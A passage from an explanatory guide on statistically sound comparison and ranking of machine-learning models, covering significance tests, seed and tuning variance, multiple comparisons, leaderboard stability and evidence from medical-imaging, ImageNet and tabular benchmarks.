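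| Tuning | Another search finds different settings | Repeat the search |

The confidence interval usually published with a score reflects only the variation from the choice of test items. It holds the trained models fixed, so it leaves out variation from the choice of training items, initialisation and tuning.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured sources of variation in benchmark results on five tasks, from classifying photographs to predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. They trained each model 200 times while varying one source and holding the rest fixed, and ran each tuning procedure 20 times. Redrawing the data caused the most variation, about as much as expected from the limited size of the test set. Initialisation generally caused less than half as much variance, and tuning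 caused about as much as initialisation. The variation was similar in size to the improvements researchers were publishing on these tasks.

The variation from different sources of randomness doesn't simply add up. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a 2025 study of language-model training, the final error had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initialisation changed, 0.0072 when only the order of the training data changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, changing both would have given about 0.0105. Each figure is rough because it comes from only five runs, but changing either source alone evidently produced most of the variation seen when both changed.

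The written claim determines which sources matter. A chemist choosing between two finished models needs to consider only the test items, because the models will not change. A researcher who claims that one training method is better than another has to consider all four, because anyone who repeats the work will get different models.

### Comparing two trained models on the same items

Suppose model A is right on 85 per cent of 500 test items and model B on 84 per cent. Give each item +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if both are right or both wrong. The average of these numbers is the gap g, and the average of their squares is d, the share of items on which exactly one model is right. Their variance is therefore d − g², and the standard error of the gap on n items is

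√((d − g²) / n)

If d is 0.10, the standard error is √((0.10 − 0.0001)/500) = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points, so the one-point gap is 0.7 standard errors. A gap conventionally counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good models would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time.

This comparison is paired, meaning it matches the two models' results item by item. Treating the scores as if they came from separate test sets would give a standard error of 2.3 points. Pairing is more precise because an unusually hard set of items lowers both scores and leaves the gap largely unchanged.

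The formula also gives the number of items a benchmark needs to detect a given gap. With about 3,840 items, a one-point gap equals 1.96 standard errors. But a true one-point gap will measure less than one point about half the time, and a test of that size would then miss it. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap requires it to equal 2.80 standard errors, which takes about 7,840 items.

| Share of items on which exactly one model is right | True gap of 1 point | True gap of 2 points | True gap of 3 points |
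|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,920 items | 970 | 430 |
| 10% | 7,840 | 1,950 | 860 |
| 20% | 15,690 | 3,920 | 1,740 |

McNemar's test uses only the items on which exactly one model is right. Say A alone is right on b of them and B alone on c. If the models are equally good, each of these items is like the toss of a fair coin. When there are at least 25 such items, the usual statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

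which the auditor compares with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. If A alone is right on 27 items and B alone on 22, the statistic is 16/49, or 0.33, and the p-value is 0.57. Equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven more than half the time.

When two models differ on fewer than 25 items, the exact binomial test is safer. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) uses it to compare two versions of a control program in real-world trials that started from the same conditions, and *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) switches to it at the same threshold. A split of 5 to 0 gives p = 0.0625, while 6 to 0 gives p = 0.031. Two models that differ on five items or fewer therefore can't be separated at the 5 per cent level, however large the test set is.

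McNemar's test works only for answers that are right or wrong. For AUROC, F1 and most other metrics, the auditor can use the paired bootstrap:

1. Draw n items at random from the n test items, allowing repeats, so that some items occur twice and others not at all.
2. Score both models on this draw and record the gap.
3. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the recorded gaps is the confidence interval.

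Both models must be scored on the same draw each time, since separate draws would throw away the benefit of pairing.

If several items come from one person, the auditor has to resample whole people rather than individual items. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of Parkinson's disease, does this for voice recordings, with 2,000 resamples. The brain-tumour collection has 3,064 images of 233 patients, or about 13 per patient. If the models' item-by-item differences have a correlation of 0.5 between images of the same patient, the variance of the gap is 1 + 12 × 0.5 = 7 times what it would be for independent images. The collection then gives only about as much precision as 440 independent images.

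Paired methods need each model's answer to every item, but many teams save only the final score. For this reason, *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) could not use McNemar's test to compare two pipelines on a set of bird photographs, although both pipelines used the same test images.

A gap that falls short of significance doesn't show that two models are equally good, because the test set may be too small to separate them. To support a claim that they are, the researcher chooses in advance the largest acceptable loss in performance and tests whether the data rule out a larger one. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* examines whether a blood test with 50 probes could replace one with 1,000, using acceptable losses of 0.05 and 0.10 in AUROC.

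### The medical imaging papers

In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined how often published gaps between models could be due to chance. They collected 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image computing, of which 126 were about image classification and 221 about segmentation (outlining an organ or tumour). Two researchers independently extracted the data from each paper.

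More than 80 per cent of the papers claimed that their method outperformed others, usually by printing its score in bold. Only 13 per cent of the classification papers and 10 per cent of the segmentation papers tested for significance. The median lead over the runner-up was 0.01 in both accuracy and the Dice score, which measures from 0 to 1 how well a model's outline overlaps an expert's. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

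The researchers then estimated the probability of a false claim, which is the probability, given the published results, that the second-ranked method is really at least as good as the winner. It can't exceed 50 per cent, because the winner scored higher. A p-value, by contrast, is the probability of a lead at least this large if the winner were no better.

For classification, each image has one of four outcomes: both methods right, only the winner right, only the runner-up right, or both wrong. The calculation starts by treating every mix of the four as equally plausible, then updates this distribution using the test counts. A computer draws many mixes from the updated distribution, and the share in which the winner is no better than the runner-up estimates the probability of a false claim. If only the winner is right on 27 images and only the runner-up on 22, that probability is about 24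 per cent.

For segmentation, the probability comes from a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, evaluated at

−√n × g / √(s_A² + s_B² − 2 r s_A s_B)

where g is the lead in average Dice score, s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores across images, and r is the correlation between them. With 62 images, a lead of 0.01, standard deviations of 0.10 and a correlation of 0.67, the probability is about 17 per cent.

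Only 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers reported enough for these calculations. The false-claim probability was above 5 per cent in 86 per cent of the classification papers and above 30 per cent in 58 per cent of them. For the segmentation papers, those shares were 53 and 25 per cent. Segmentation did better despite its smaller test sets because each image gets a graded score instead of being marked right or wrong. Christodoulou and colleagues found that supporting a lead of 0.01 would require a test set at least eight times larger for a typical classification paper, and one ten times larger for a typical segmentation paper.

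The estimates depend on how similar the models' errors are, which papers rarely report. To estimate this similarity for classification, the researchers ran five network designs on 12 medical imaging tasks and found that two models were both right on a median of 67 per cent of images. They assumed this figure, or the nearest possible value, for every paper.

This assumption tends to overstate the probability of a false claim when models are accurate. Two models that score 85 and 84 per cent make mistakes on at most 31 per cent of images between them, so both must be right on at least 69 per cent. The method would therefore use 69 per cent, which implies that the models never make a mistake on the same image. On 500 images, that gives a false-claim probability of about 34 per cent. If both models are right on 83 per cent of images, the upper quartile in the researchers' experiment, the probability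 is about 11 per cent. Competing models usually share some errors, so the true probability for such a paper is probably nearer 11 per cent than 34 per cent, though still above 5 per cent. Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with the lower and upper quartiles, and their conclusion held.

Other simplifications make the estimates too lenient. The calculation accounts only for the choice of test images, not for variation from training or tuning. It also uses the published scores without correction, even if a team tried many versions of its method on the test set and reported the best one.

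### Comparing two training methods

When data are scarce, researchers often compare methods by cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves as the test set once, as in the drug-response study by Bernett and colleagues. Each part yields one gap between the two models' scores, and repeating the procedure with new divisions yields more. An ordinary t-test on these gaps is wrong because it assumes that they are independent, but the models are trained on overlapping data. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their items.

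The standard repair is the corrected resampled t-test of Nadeau and Bengio. If J splits give an average gap m with standard deviation s, the statistic is

t = m / (s × √(1/J + n_test/n_train))

where n_test and n_train are the sizes of the test and training portions. The ordinary test has only 1/J under the root. With five folds, the extra term makes the standard error exactly 1.5 times larger. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) works through an example with 50 splits, an average gap of 0.025, a standard deviation of 0.040 and one test item for every nine training items. The ordinary test gives t = 4.42 and p = 0.000055, while the corrected test gives t = 1.73 and p = 0.091.

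More repetitions make the ordinary test more misleading. With 500 splits and the same average gap, its t would rise to 14 even though the data had not changed. The corrected t would rise only to 1.86.

Large gaps remain significant after the correction. *HGPRGDel* (2026) describes a method for choosing which genes to delete from a microbe. The correction increased the standard errors by half, but the method's lead over the previous one was still significant on all three microbial models.

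The correction is an approximation, since *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) cites a proof that no method can estimate the variance of cross-validation without bias in every case. It is also cautious, as *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) notes, and *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) suggests it may be too cautious. Under the correction's assumption, 20 random splits with a fifth of the data for testing should be as precise as one test set about four times larger. On real data, they were as precise as one up to 11 times larger. But the study measured the precision of a single method's score, and the precision of a gap between two methods may differ.

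Cross-validation reuses one dataset, so if all the projects in a software dataset come from a few companies, no number of splits will show whether a method works at other companies.

On a benchmark with a fixed split, researchers can retrain each method with several seeds. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, 18,600 training runs in all, and changed nothing but the seed. Three sizes of an image network called ResNet, tested on 420 aerial photographs, gave these results:

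| Network | Average accuracy over 100 seeds | Standard deviation | Gap between best and worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 91.30% | 0.93 | 5.24 points |
| ResNet50 | 90.55% | 0.93 | 4.05 points |
| ResNet101 | 90.07% | 1.03 | 4.76 points |

ResNet18 outperforms ResNet50 by 0.75 points on average. The difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so ResNet50 would score better in roughly a quarter of single-run comparisons.

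Averages can also hide occasional failures. In the forecasting experiments, which predicted quantities such as road traffic and electrical transformer temperatures, about three in 100 runs were unusually bad, compared with one in 100 for image classification. A researcher who trains a model three times will usually miss such runs.

Three seeds are also too few for some tests. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which many researchers use because it does not assume the gaps follow a bell curve, compares the sizes and directions of the paired gaps. With three pairs, its p-value can't fall below 0.25, even if one method wins every time by a wide margin. The test needs at least six pairs to produce a p-value below 0.05.

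Bouthillier and colleagues propose a rule that is easier to interpret than a p-value. The researcher trains both methods many times, each time on a new split with new seeds, and counts the share of paired runs that the new method wins. The researcher accepts the new method as better if the confidence interval for that share lies entirely above 50 per cent and its upper end exceeds 75 per cent. The second condition excludes advantages that are certain but tiny. In their simulations, comparing one run of each method found an improvement about 10 per cent of the time when there was none, and missed about 75 per cent of real improvements. With 50 runs, their rule reduced these errors to about 5 and 30 per cent.

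| What the auditor is comparing | Suitable method | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Two trained models, with right-or-wrong answers | McNemar's test or the paired standard error | Training items, initialisation, tuning |
| Two trained models, with another metric or several items per patient | Paired bootstrap, drawing whole patients | Training items, initialisation, tuning |
| Two methods, by cross-validation | Corrected resampled t-test | Tuning, unless each fold repeats it |
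| Two methods that are cheap to retrain | Share of paired runs that each wins | Tuning, unless each run repeats it |

### When retraining is too expensive

Many claims about models can be tested without retraining. This matters because training a large model can take a team's whole budget, and researchers often object that they can't afford to repeat it. A hospital choosing between two finished models, or between two it can use only through a company's interface, should compare those models on enough test items. Retraining matters when the claim is that a method is better.

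Comparing models on the basis of single training runs is risky, because changing the random seed alone can shift the score. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, further trained a language model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Several changes to the training data had seemed to affect its score on a 1,000-item test. They then trained one version three times, changing only the seed, and the scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect they had measured, and five conclusions they had already written down no longer held. They could not have detected this problem from the usual margin of error for a test of that size, 3.4 points either way. Part of the drop in the worst run was a formatting failure, since 41 per cent of its answers lacked the final line that the scoring code looked for.

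They estimate that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each version, and that confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. They could not do that many runs in either case. They advise repeating one run before trying any improvements. A large difference between the two scores is a useful warning, but a small one is weak evidence that scores vary little between runs. If the repeat had been the run that scored 76.4, the variation would have looked like 0.2 points.

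Tuning each method only once gives some of the information in less computing time. Bouthillier and colleagues did this, then changed the split, the initialisation and everything else at random in every later run. A set of 100 runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when they repeated the tuning each time. Depending on the task, the faster set was as precise as 2 to 100 runs with repeated tuning. Changing only the initialisation, the common practice, never gave more precision than about two such runs, so a team with time for only a few runs should change as much as possible between them.

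When even a second training run isn't feasible, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much the score varies between the last few saved copies of the model from a single run. This requires only extra testing. It can't reveal a run that went wrong from the start, such as the one that scored 68.7, because all its late copies would be similarly poor.

A team could also repeat the training on a smaller version of the model, but the spread in its results may not match the full model's. Coakley and Gundersen found no consistent relation between size and spread for image models, while smaller forecasting models usually varied less than larger ones. A team that cannot do any of this can still report that its model beat another on the test, without claiming that its method caused the improvement.

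### Picking the best of many

The methods so far assume that the auditor chose the two models before seeing the scores. Leaderboard readers instead choose after the scores are known, because they look at whichever model ranked first.

Suppose ten models each have a true accuracy of 85 per cent and take the same 500-item test. Each score has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/500), or 1.6 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so if the models' errors are independent, the top score should be about 87.5 per cent. The winner would lead the runner-up by about 0.9 points on average, even though all ten are equally accurate. That is close to the median lead in the MICCAI classification papers.

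Models that make similar mistakes get more similar scores, which reduces the effect. If, for any two models, exactly one is right on 10 per cent of the items, the expected top score is about 86.5 per cent.

The same thing happens when one team trains a model with many seeds and publishes the best run. ResNet101 has the lowest average in Coakley and Gundersen's table, at 90.07 per cent, but the best of ten ResNet101 runs would score about 91.7 per cent, higher than ResNet18's average.

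New test items remove this bias. The auditor picks the winner on the old items and scores it on the new ones, where its earlier luck doesn't help. (A field that reuses one test set for years gives this kind of luck many more chances.)

If no new items are available, the auditor should make the significance tests stricter. Ten models form 45 pairs, and testing each at the 5 per cent level would produce about two false differences on average if all the models were equal. Holm's procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The study of software-effort estimates applies this procedure to 20 tests.

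When hundreds of models are compared, the threshold becomes so strict that few gaps pass it, and Bouthillier and colleagues accept that choosing a winner is then partly arbitrary. They recommend highlighting every model whose score is within the margin of error of the best one. A scientist can then choose among those models by cost, speed or ease of use.

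## Testing whether the order holds under other ranking rules and on new data

Most benchmarks cover several datasets or metrics, and someone has to combine the results into one ranking. Two reasonable ways of combining them can produce different winners, even when every gap between models is too large to be due to chance. An auditor can rebuild the ranking under other rules, then on other data, and measure how much the order changes.

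### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. The auditor takes every possible pair of models, counts the pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders, and calculates

tau = 1 − 2 × (disagreeing pairs) / (all pairs)

Suppose five models rank A, B, C, D, E on one dataset and B, A, C, E, D on another. Five models form ten pairs, and the rankings differ on two of them, A against B and D against E. Kendall's tau is 1 − 2 × 2/10 = 0.6. A pair picked at random has the same order in both rankings with probability (1 + tau)/2, which is 80 per cent here.

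Tau gives a swap at the bottom the same weight as a swap at the top. It is 0.8 whether only D and E change places or only A and B do, but the second swap changes the winner, so the auditor should always report the winner separately. Tau also means little when there are few models. Four models have only 24 possible orders, so two unrelated rankings will match perfectly about 4 per cent of the time.

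### How the ranking rule can pick the winner

In this invented example, four models each have a score on three datasets.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Dataset 2 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Dataset 3 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Mean score | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Mean rank, A and B only | 1.67 | 1.33 | | |
| Mean rank, all four | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 3.67 |

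If only A and B compete, A wins on mean score, but B wins on mean rank because it comes first on two of the three datasets. When C and D join, A wins on mean rank too, even though A's and B's scores stay the same and neither C nor D beats A on any dataset. The winner changes because C and D both land between A and B on the first dataset, which pushes B from second place there to fourth.

The same problem occurs in elections, where a candidate with no chance of winning can change who wins. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the theorem on single noisy labels, compares the two in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He notes that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top models, and that rankings are more sensitive to such irrelevant changes when the tasks are more diverse.

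Mean scores avoid this problem, but they give most weight to the dataset where the scores differ most. A's whole lead comes from dataset 1. Averaging also makes no sense if one dataset reports an error in degrees and another a percentage. Counting head-to-head wins avoids both problems, but the results can form a cycle. If three datasets rank three models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two datasets to one.

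The written claim should determine the ranking rule. A laboratory that will use one model on work like all three datasets, and whose losses grow in proportion to the size of the errors, should rank by mean score and pick A. A researcher who wants the model most likely to beat its rival on the next dataset should count wins and pick B. The auditor should choose the rule, like the metric, before seeing the results, and can then run the other rules and report whether the same model still ranks first.

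### What happened to the imaging competitions

The founding study of this problem is *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (2018), for which Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues collected every such competition they could find up to the end of 2016. The 150 competitions had 549 tasks, most of them about outlining an organ or a tumour, and the median task had 20 test cases. Organisers used 97 different metrics, half of them in only one task, and gave no reason for their choice in 77 per cent of tasks. They also used ten different methods to combine several metrics into a final rank.

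The researchers then asked the organisers of all 14 outlining competitions held in 2015 for each team's result on each test case. Thirteen could supply them, which left 56 usable tasks to rank again under different choices.

Even a seemingly trivial change of metric affected the ranking. The Hausdorff distance is the distance from one outline to the point on the other that lies farthest from it, so a single stray speck can ruin an otherwise good score. A common variant ignores the most extreme 5 per cent of distances. In one task, switching to this variant moved the team ranked last of ten to first.

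The ranking rule also affected the order. Organisers can average each team's scores and then rank the teams, or rank the teams on each case and then average the ranks, using either a mean or a median. In some tasks, nearly every team changed position when the rule changed. Tau was sometimes fairly high even when the rankings changed seriously, and the study gives examples with values of 0.74 and 0.85.

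The evidence on annotators is thinner. Only four tasks had outlines from several people, which gave 13 pairs of annotators to compare. Replacing one annotator's outlines with the other's changed the ranking in 2 of the 13 pairs by the Dice score, in 6 by the Hausdorff distance and in 8 by its variant. These counts include changes below first place. The Dice rankings stayed fairly similar, with a tau of at least 0.78, but one pair of Hausdorff rankings had a tau of −0.02, about what two random orders would give.

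Maier-Hein and colleagues also found that teams could cheat by submitting only their most plausible results. Most organisers did not say how they treated missing results, and some left them out of the average. A quarter of the 419 losing entries would have won this way, and in 9 per cent of the tasks any team could have won.

These competitions were small, and a benchmark with thousands of test items may not be as fragile. But 20 cases is normal in much of medicine. In one task, two thirds of the losing teams could have come first if the organisers had dropped a single case.

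### Resampling the whole ranking

Resampling shows how much a ranking depends on which cases happened to be in the test. The paired bootstrap does this for one gap between two models. Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2021), in *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*, describe the version for a full leaderboard:

1. Rank all the models on the n test cases by the chosen rule. Give a missing result the worst possible value, which also closes the loophole above.
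2. Draw n cases at random, allowing repeats. On average the draw contains about 63 per cent of the original cases.
3. Apply the complete ranking rule to the draw, including any averaging across metrics.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and record every model's rank each time.
5. Report each model's median rank and the range that covers the middle 95 per cent of its ranks. Calculate tau between each new ranking and the original.

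The method was tested on two simulated competitions, each with five models and 50 cases. In one, the models' scores came from ranges that did not overlap, so the best model won on every case. In the other, all five models' scores came from the same distribution, so any difference between them was due to chance. Both competitions produced the same ranking table, but under resampling, tau was 1 in every draw from the first competition and varied widely in the second.

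In the earlier example of two models that score 85 and 84 per cent on 500 items, the better one would stay ahead in about three quarters of the draws. In the 2018 study, the winner's first place was stable in only 21 per cent of the 56 tasks by the Dice score, and in 11 and 9 per cent by the two Hausdorff metrics. Using the mean instead of the median made rankings in the same experiments more stable, as did averaging scores before ranking.

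The recent autoPET II competition, in which teams outlined tumours on whole-body scans, used the method. *AutoPET Challenge on Fully Automated Lesion Segmentation in Oncologic PET/CT Imaging* (Dexl, Gatidis and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 17 teams on 200 private test scans. The organisers ranked entries on three metrics, counting the Dice score twice. The winning team, BAMF Health, was fifth on Dice and third on each of the others. Over 1,000 resamples, its ranks overlapped with those of several rivals, and three alternative ranking rules each changed the leaderboard. Dexl and colleagues conclude that no method was a clear winner, which is more useful for a hospital to know than which team came first.

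Resampling cannot show everything. Every draw comes from the same 200 scans, so it reveals nothing about a hospital that supplied none of them.

### Whether a benchmark has enough datasets

When a benchmark contains many datasets, its ranking may also depend on which ones its builders collected. *STRABLE* (2026) offers a way to estimate how much a different collection would change the ranking. It compares 445 combinations of methods on 108 real tables that contain both text and numbers, from fields such as commerce, food and education.

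They treated the 108 tables as a sample from all the tables they might have found. They split the collection at random into two halves of 54 tables, ranked the methods on each half, and calculated tau between the two rankings. Tau averaged 0.86 over many splits, which means that, on average, 7 per cent of the pairs of methods were in opposite orders in the two rankings.

The benchmark has too few tables to form two separate sets of 108, so the developers repeated the comparison with smaller subsets, fitted a curve to the results and extended it to 108 tables. Two independent benchmarks of that size should have a tau of about 0.90. The tau between the existing benchmark's order and the true order, meaning the order over all possible tables, should be about 0.93, which leaves roughly 3.5 per cent of model pairs in the wrong order.

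The second figure is higher because the true order contains no sampling error, whereas either of two finite benchmarks can be wrong. Suppose each independently gets a certain pair wrong with probability p. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). If p is 5 per cent, they disagree 9.5 per cent of the time, nearly double the error rate. If the two models are so close that p is 50 per cent, the two rates are equal. A real leaderboard mixes clear pairs with close ones, and *STRABLE* puts the overall factor at about 1.41 for a benchmark of finite size. Dividing 0.10 by 1.41 gives 0.07, and subtracting that from 1 gives 0.93.

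For smaller benchmarks, an auditor can therefore estimate roughly how far the whole benchmark is from the true order by taking 1 minus the tau between two halves and dividing by 2. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of datasets, so using the whole benchmark instead of half divides the disagreement by about 1.41. Comparing with the true order instead of another benchmark divides it by about 1.41 again, for a total factor of 2. If the halves of a 20-dataset benchmark have a tau of 0.6, the whole benchmark has a tau of about 0.8 with the true order, and about one pair of models in ten is ranked the wrong way round.

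All of this assumes that the scientist's next dataset comes from the same population as the benchmark's. *STRABLE* shows where that assumption fails. It compares the ranking on each field's tables with the full ranking, and does the same for random sets of the same number of tables to see how much disagreement small samples cause by chance. Six of the fields agreed with the full ranking about as well as the random sets did and education was borderline, but the six food tables had a tau of only 0.27, lower than chance would explain. Food tables contain long product reviews. Tau was 0.09 between the third of the tables with the fewest words per cell and the third with the most, so the two groups had almost unrelated rankings. Large language models helped with long text, while simple text encodings were enough for short categories. The score of 0.93 for the whole collection is therefore weak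 evidence that the ranking will hold on tables full of doctors' notes.

### Why rankings often repeat

Despite this fragility, a good deal of evidence supports Hardt's view that models often keep the same order on new data even when their scores change.

The best-known test of this idea is Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. This is the study that rebuilt the ImageNet test set, on which models lost 11 to 14 points but kept roughly the same order. The researchers drew new photographs from the original source and a similar time period, and gave new annotators the original instructions. They also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, where a decade's worth of models lost 3 to 15 points and again kept nearly the same order. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was close to

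1.11 × (old accuracy) − 20.2 points

A model that scored 80 per cent on the old test would be expected to score about 68.6 on the new one, and a model that scored 75 about 63.1. The gap between them grows from 5 points to about 5.5.

The researchers used this pattern to work out why the scores fell. The most likely explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. When the researchers kept only the easiest candidate images, the old accuracies came back almost exactly. Chance could not explain the drop, because a score measured on 10,000 images is accurate to within about a point. A decade of tuning on the same test images is also an unlikely cause. It should have made the newest models lose the most, since their designers had had the most chances to tune, but those models lost the least. AlexNet, from 2012, lost 12.5 points on ImageNet, while the top-ranked model lost 10.7.

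The ranking was less stable at the top of the table than elsewhere. On the new images, the first-placed ImageNet model fell to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, although both scored 72.2 per cent.

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) set out to build a dataset as unlike ImageNet as possible, except in size. ImageNot has 1,000 categories with 1,000 images each, but none of the categories come from ImageNet, and no human checked the labels. A program picked the images from a huge web crawl by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions. They then trained nine landmark network designs on it from scratch, from AlexNet to models of the 2020s. They fixed the same tuning budget for every model in advance to avoid nudging the models towards the expected order.

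The nine designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. If the two orders were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 362,880. Accuracy was far lower, at about 40 to 60 per cent compared with 57 to 85 on ImageNet, but each design's improvement over AlexNet was nearly the same on both datasets (correlation 0.99).

The experiment suggests that the field would have picked the same winners if it had used a quite different set of photographs. It is weaker evidence about models with similar scores, because the researchers chose designs that marked big steps forward. When they trained the models on CIFAR-10, several of the best were within each other's margin of error. They also warn against applying the result to other uses of benchmarks, such as measuring what a model can do.

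*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) gives another reason for care when ranking the top models. It rescored ImageNet models against new human judgments. Old and new scores rose together among the weaker half of the models but were less closely related among the stronger ones. Some models' answers matched the new judgments more often than the original labels did.

### Reusing one test set

Textbooks advise researchers to use a test set only once, because the best result from many attempts is partly due to luck, but machine-learning researchers use the same test set thousands of times. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) ask why years of this reuse did not make ImageNet useless as a benchmark.

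If researchers choose k models without looking at the test results, the largest error among the k scores grows roughly as √(log k / n), where n is the number of test items. For 1,000 models and 10,000 items, this is about 0.026, or 2.6 points. If each new model depends on the earlier scores, the error can in the worst case grow as √(k/n), which is about 0.32 here. An error of 32 points would make a leaderboard meaningless. (Both formulas leave out constant factors.)

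Real benchmarks are far from the worst case. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs compared two leaderboards in more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants could check their progress on the public leaderboard as often as the rules allowed, while the final ranking came from separate data that the organisers used once. Roelofs found little sign of substantial overfitting to the public data.

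Mania and colleagues explain part of this by the similarity between models. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two of them were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of the images on average, compared with the 62 per cent expected if their mistakes were unrelated. A test set that happens to favour one model therefore tends to favour similar ones too, so testing another similar model adds little to the chance of a false winner. By the standard calculation, 257,397 models could be tested on the 50,000 ImageNet images with a 95 per cent chance that every score was within one percentage point of the truth. Allowing for similarity makes that number about four times larger. Both counts assume that nobody chose a model in response to earlier results. For the more realistic case in which people do, the paper gives a weaker guarantee that also improves when the models are alike.

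The figures depend heavily on the size of the test. At ImageNet's average accuracy of 75.6 per cent, a test needs about 7,100 items for one model's score to fall within one percentage point of its true accuracy 95 per cent of the time. The Tox21 test set has only 647 compounds, so it lacks the margin in size that protected ImageNet against repeated reuse, although similarity among the models tested may limit the effect of reuse to some extent.

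### Whether applied fields meet the conditions

Hardt himself states some of the conditions on his argument. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) reported that he considers benchmarks "fundamentally broken" but fixable. The ImageNet models learned from the same training images, so a higher score meant a better method. Language models learn from different web data, so a ranking can partly reflect which models were trained on more material like the test. Hardt proposes training every model further on the same task-specific data before testing it.

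The table sets the conditions behind the ImageNet results against what applied scientists usually have.

| Condition | ImageNet and its remakes | Applied benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| The models learned from the same data | Mostly yes | Often not, since many start from networks pretrained on different collections |
| The test is large | 50,000 images, or 10,000 in the remake | 647 compounds in Tox21, and a median of 500 images in the MICCAI classification papers |
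| The models differ a lot | From 57 to 83 per cent over a few years | A median lead of one point in those papers |
| New data resemble the old | Other photographs from the web | Another hospital, a new protein family, next year's molecules |
| Training data are plentiful | About a million images | Often tens to a few hundred simulations in engineering |

The source of the data seems to matter a great deal. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt took 19 networks trained on ImageNet and trained them further on six practical tasks, such as finding diabetic eye damage, using images that people had collected for those tasks rather than scraped from the web. They tuned every network extensively. For the networks that scored above 70 per cent on ImageNet, they then calculated how much the score on each practical task changed with each extra ImageNet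 point, with every metric on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Gain per extra ImageNet point |
|---|---|
| Proteins in cells, from microscope images | 0.29 |
| Wild animals, from automatic cameras | 0.11 |
| Skin cancer | 0.05 |
| Diseased cassava leaves | 0.02 |
| Diabetic eye damage | 0.01 |
| Land use, from satellites | 0.00 |

A network that scored ten points higher on ImageNet could be expected to gain only a tenth of a point in grading eye damage. The task still had room for improvement, because better data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) improved results where newer networks did not. Kornblith and others had earlier found steady gains on 12 other datasets, all of which came from the web. ImageNot differs from ImageNet but also came from the web, so it does not settle whether the order holds on X-rays.

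In engineering, the best model can depend on the amount of training data. In *PhysicsBench*, Lee, Jeong and Kang (2026) ranked 66 models that generate designs or predict how designs will behave, such as how air will flow around a car. They trained the models on four sizes of dataset, from small to extra large. The top model changed with dataset size in six of the seven tasks, and no model led more than one task. Some of those changes may be between nearly tied models, whose order a different random seed would reverse. But a model's rank on large academic datasets was a weak guide to its rank on small ones, so a firm with 80 crash simulations should look for a ranking made with about 80.

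Applied scientists can therefore rely on Hardt's conclusion when they compare clearly different models trained on the same data, test them on a large test set, and use them on similar cases. For most of them, at least one of these conditions fails, and they can only find out whether the order holds by testing the models on new data.

### Tests on new data

Before scoring anything, the auditor freezes the models, the metric and the ranking rule. Then every model takes the new test, and the auditor calculates tau between the old ranking and the new one. A low tau alone proves little, because small tests disagree by chance. Suppose the old test has 1,000 scans and a new hospital supplies 100. The auditor can draw 100 of the old scans at random, rank the models on those and on the remaining 900, and repeat this a few hundred times. If the tau between the two is usually between 0.4 and 0.9 and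 the new hospital gives 0.5, its ranking is no stranger than a random sample. If it gives 0.1, something about the hospital has changed the order. (Changing the mix of molecules in a chemistry test can do the same.)

The new data should be a fresh sample of the cases the scientist cares about. Adding items that current models get wrong does not provide such a sample, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that its researchers have proved that progress on benchmarks built this way can stall after a few rounds.

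**Another site.** The autoPET II organisers gave teams 1,014 training scans from one hospital in Tübingen, then tested their models on five groups of patients. The table shows the entry with the highest average Dice score in each group.

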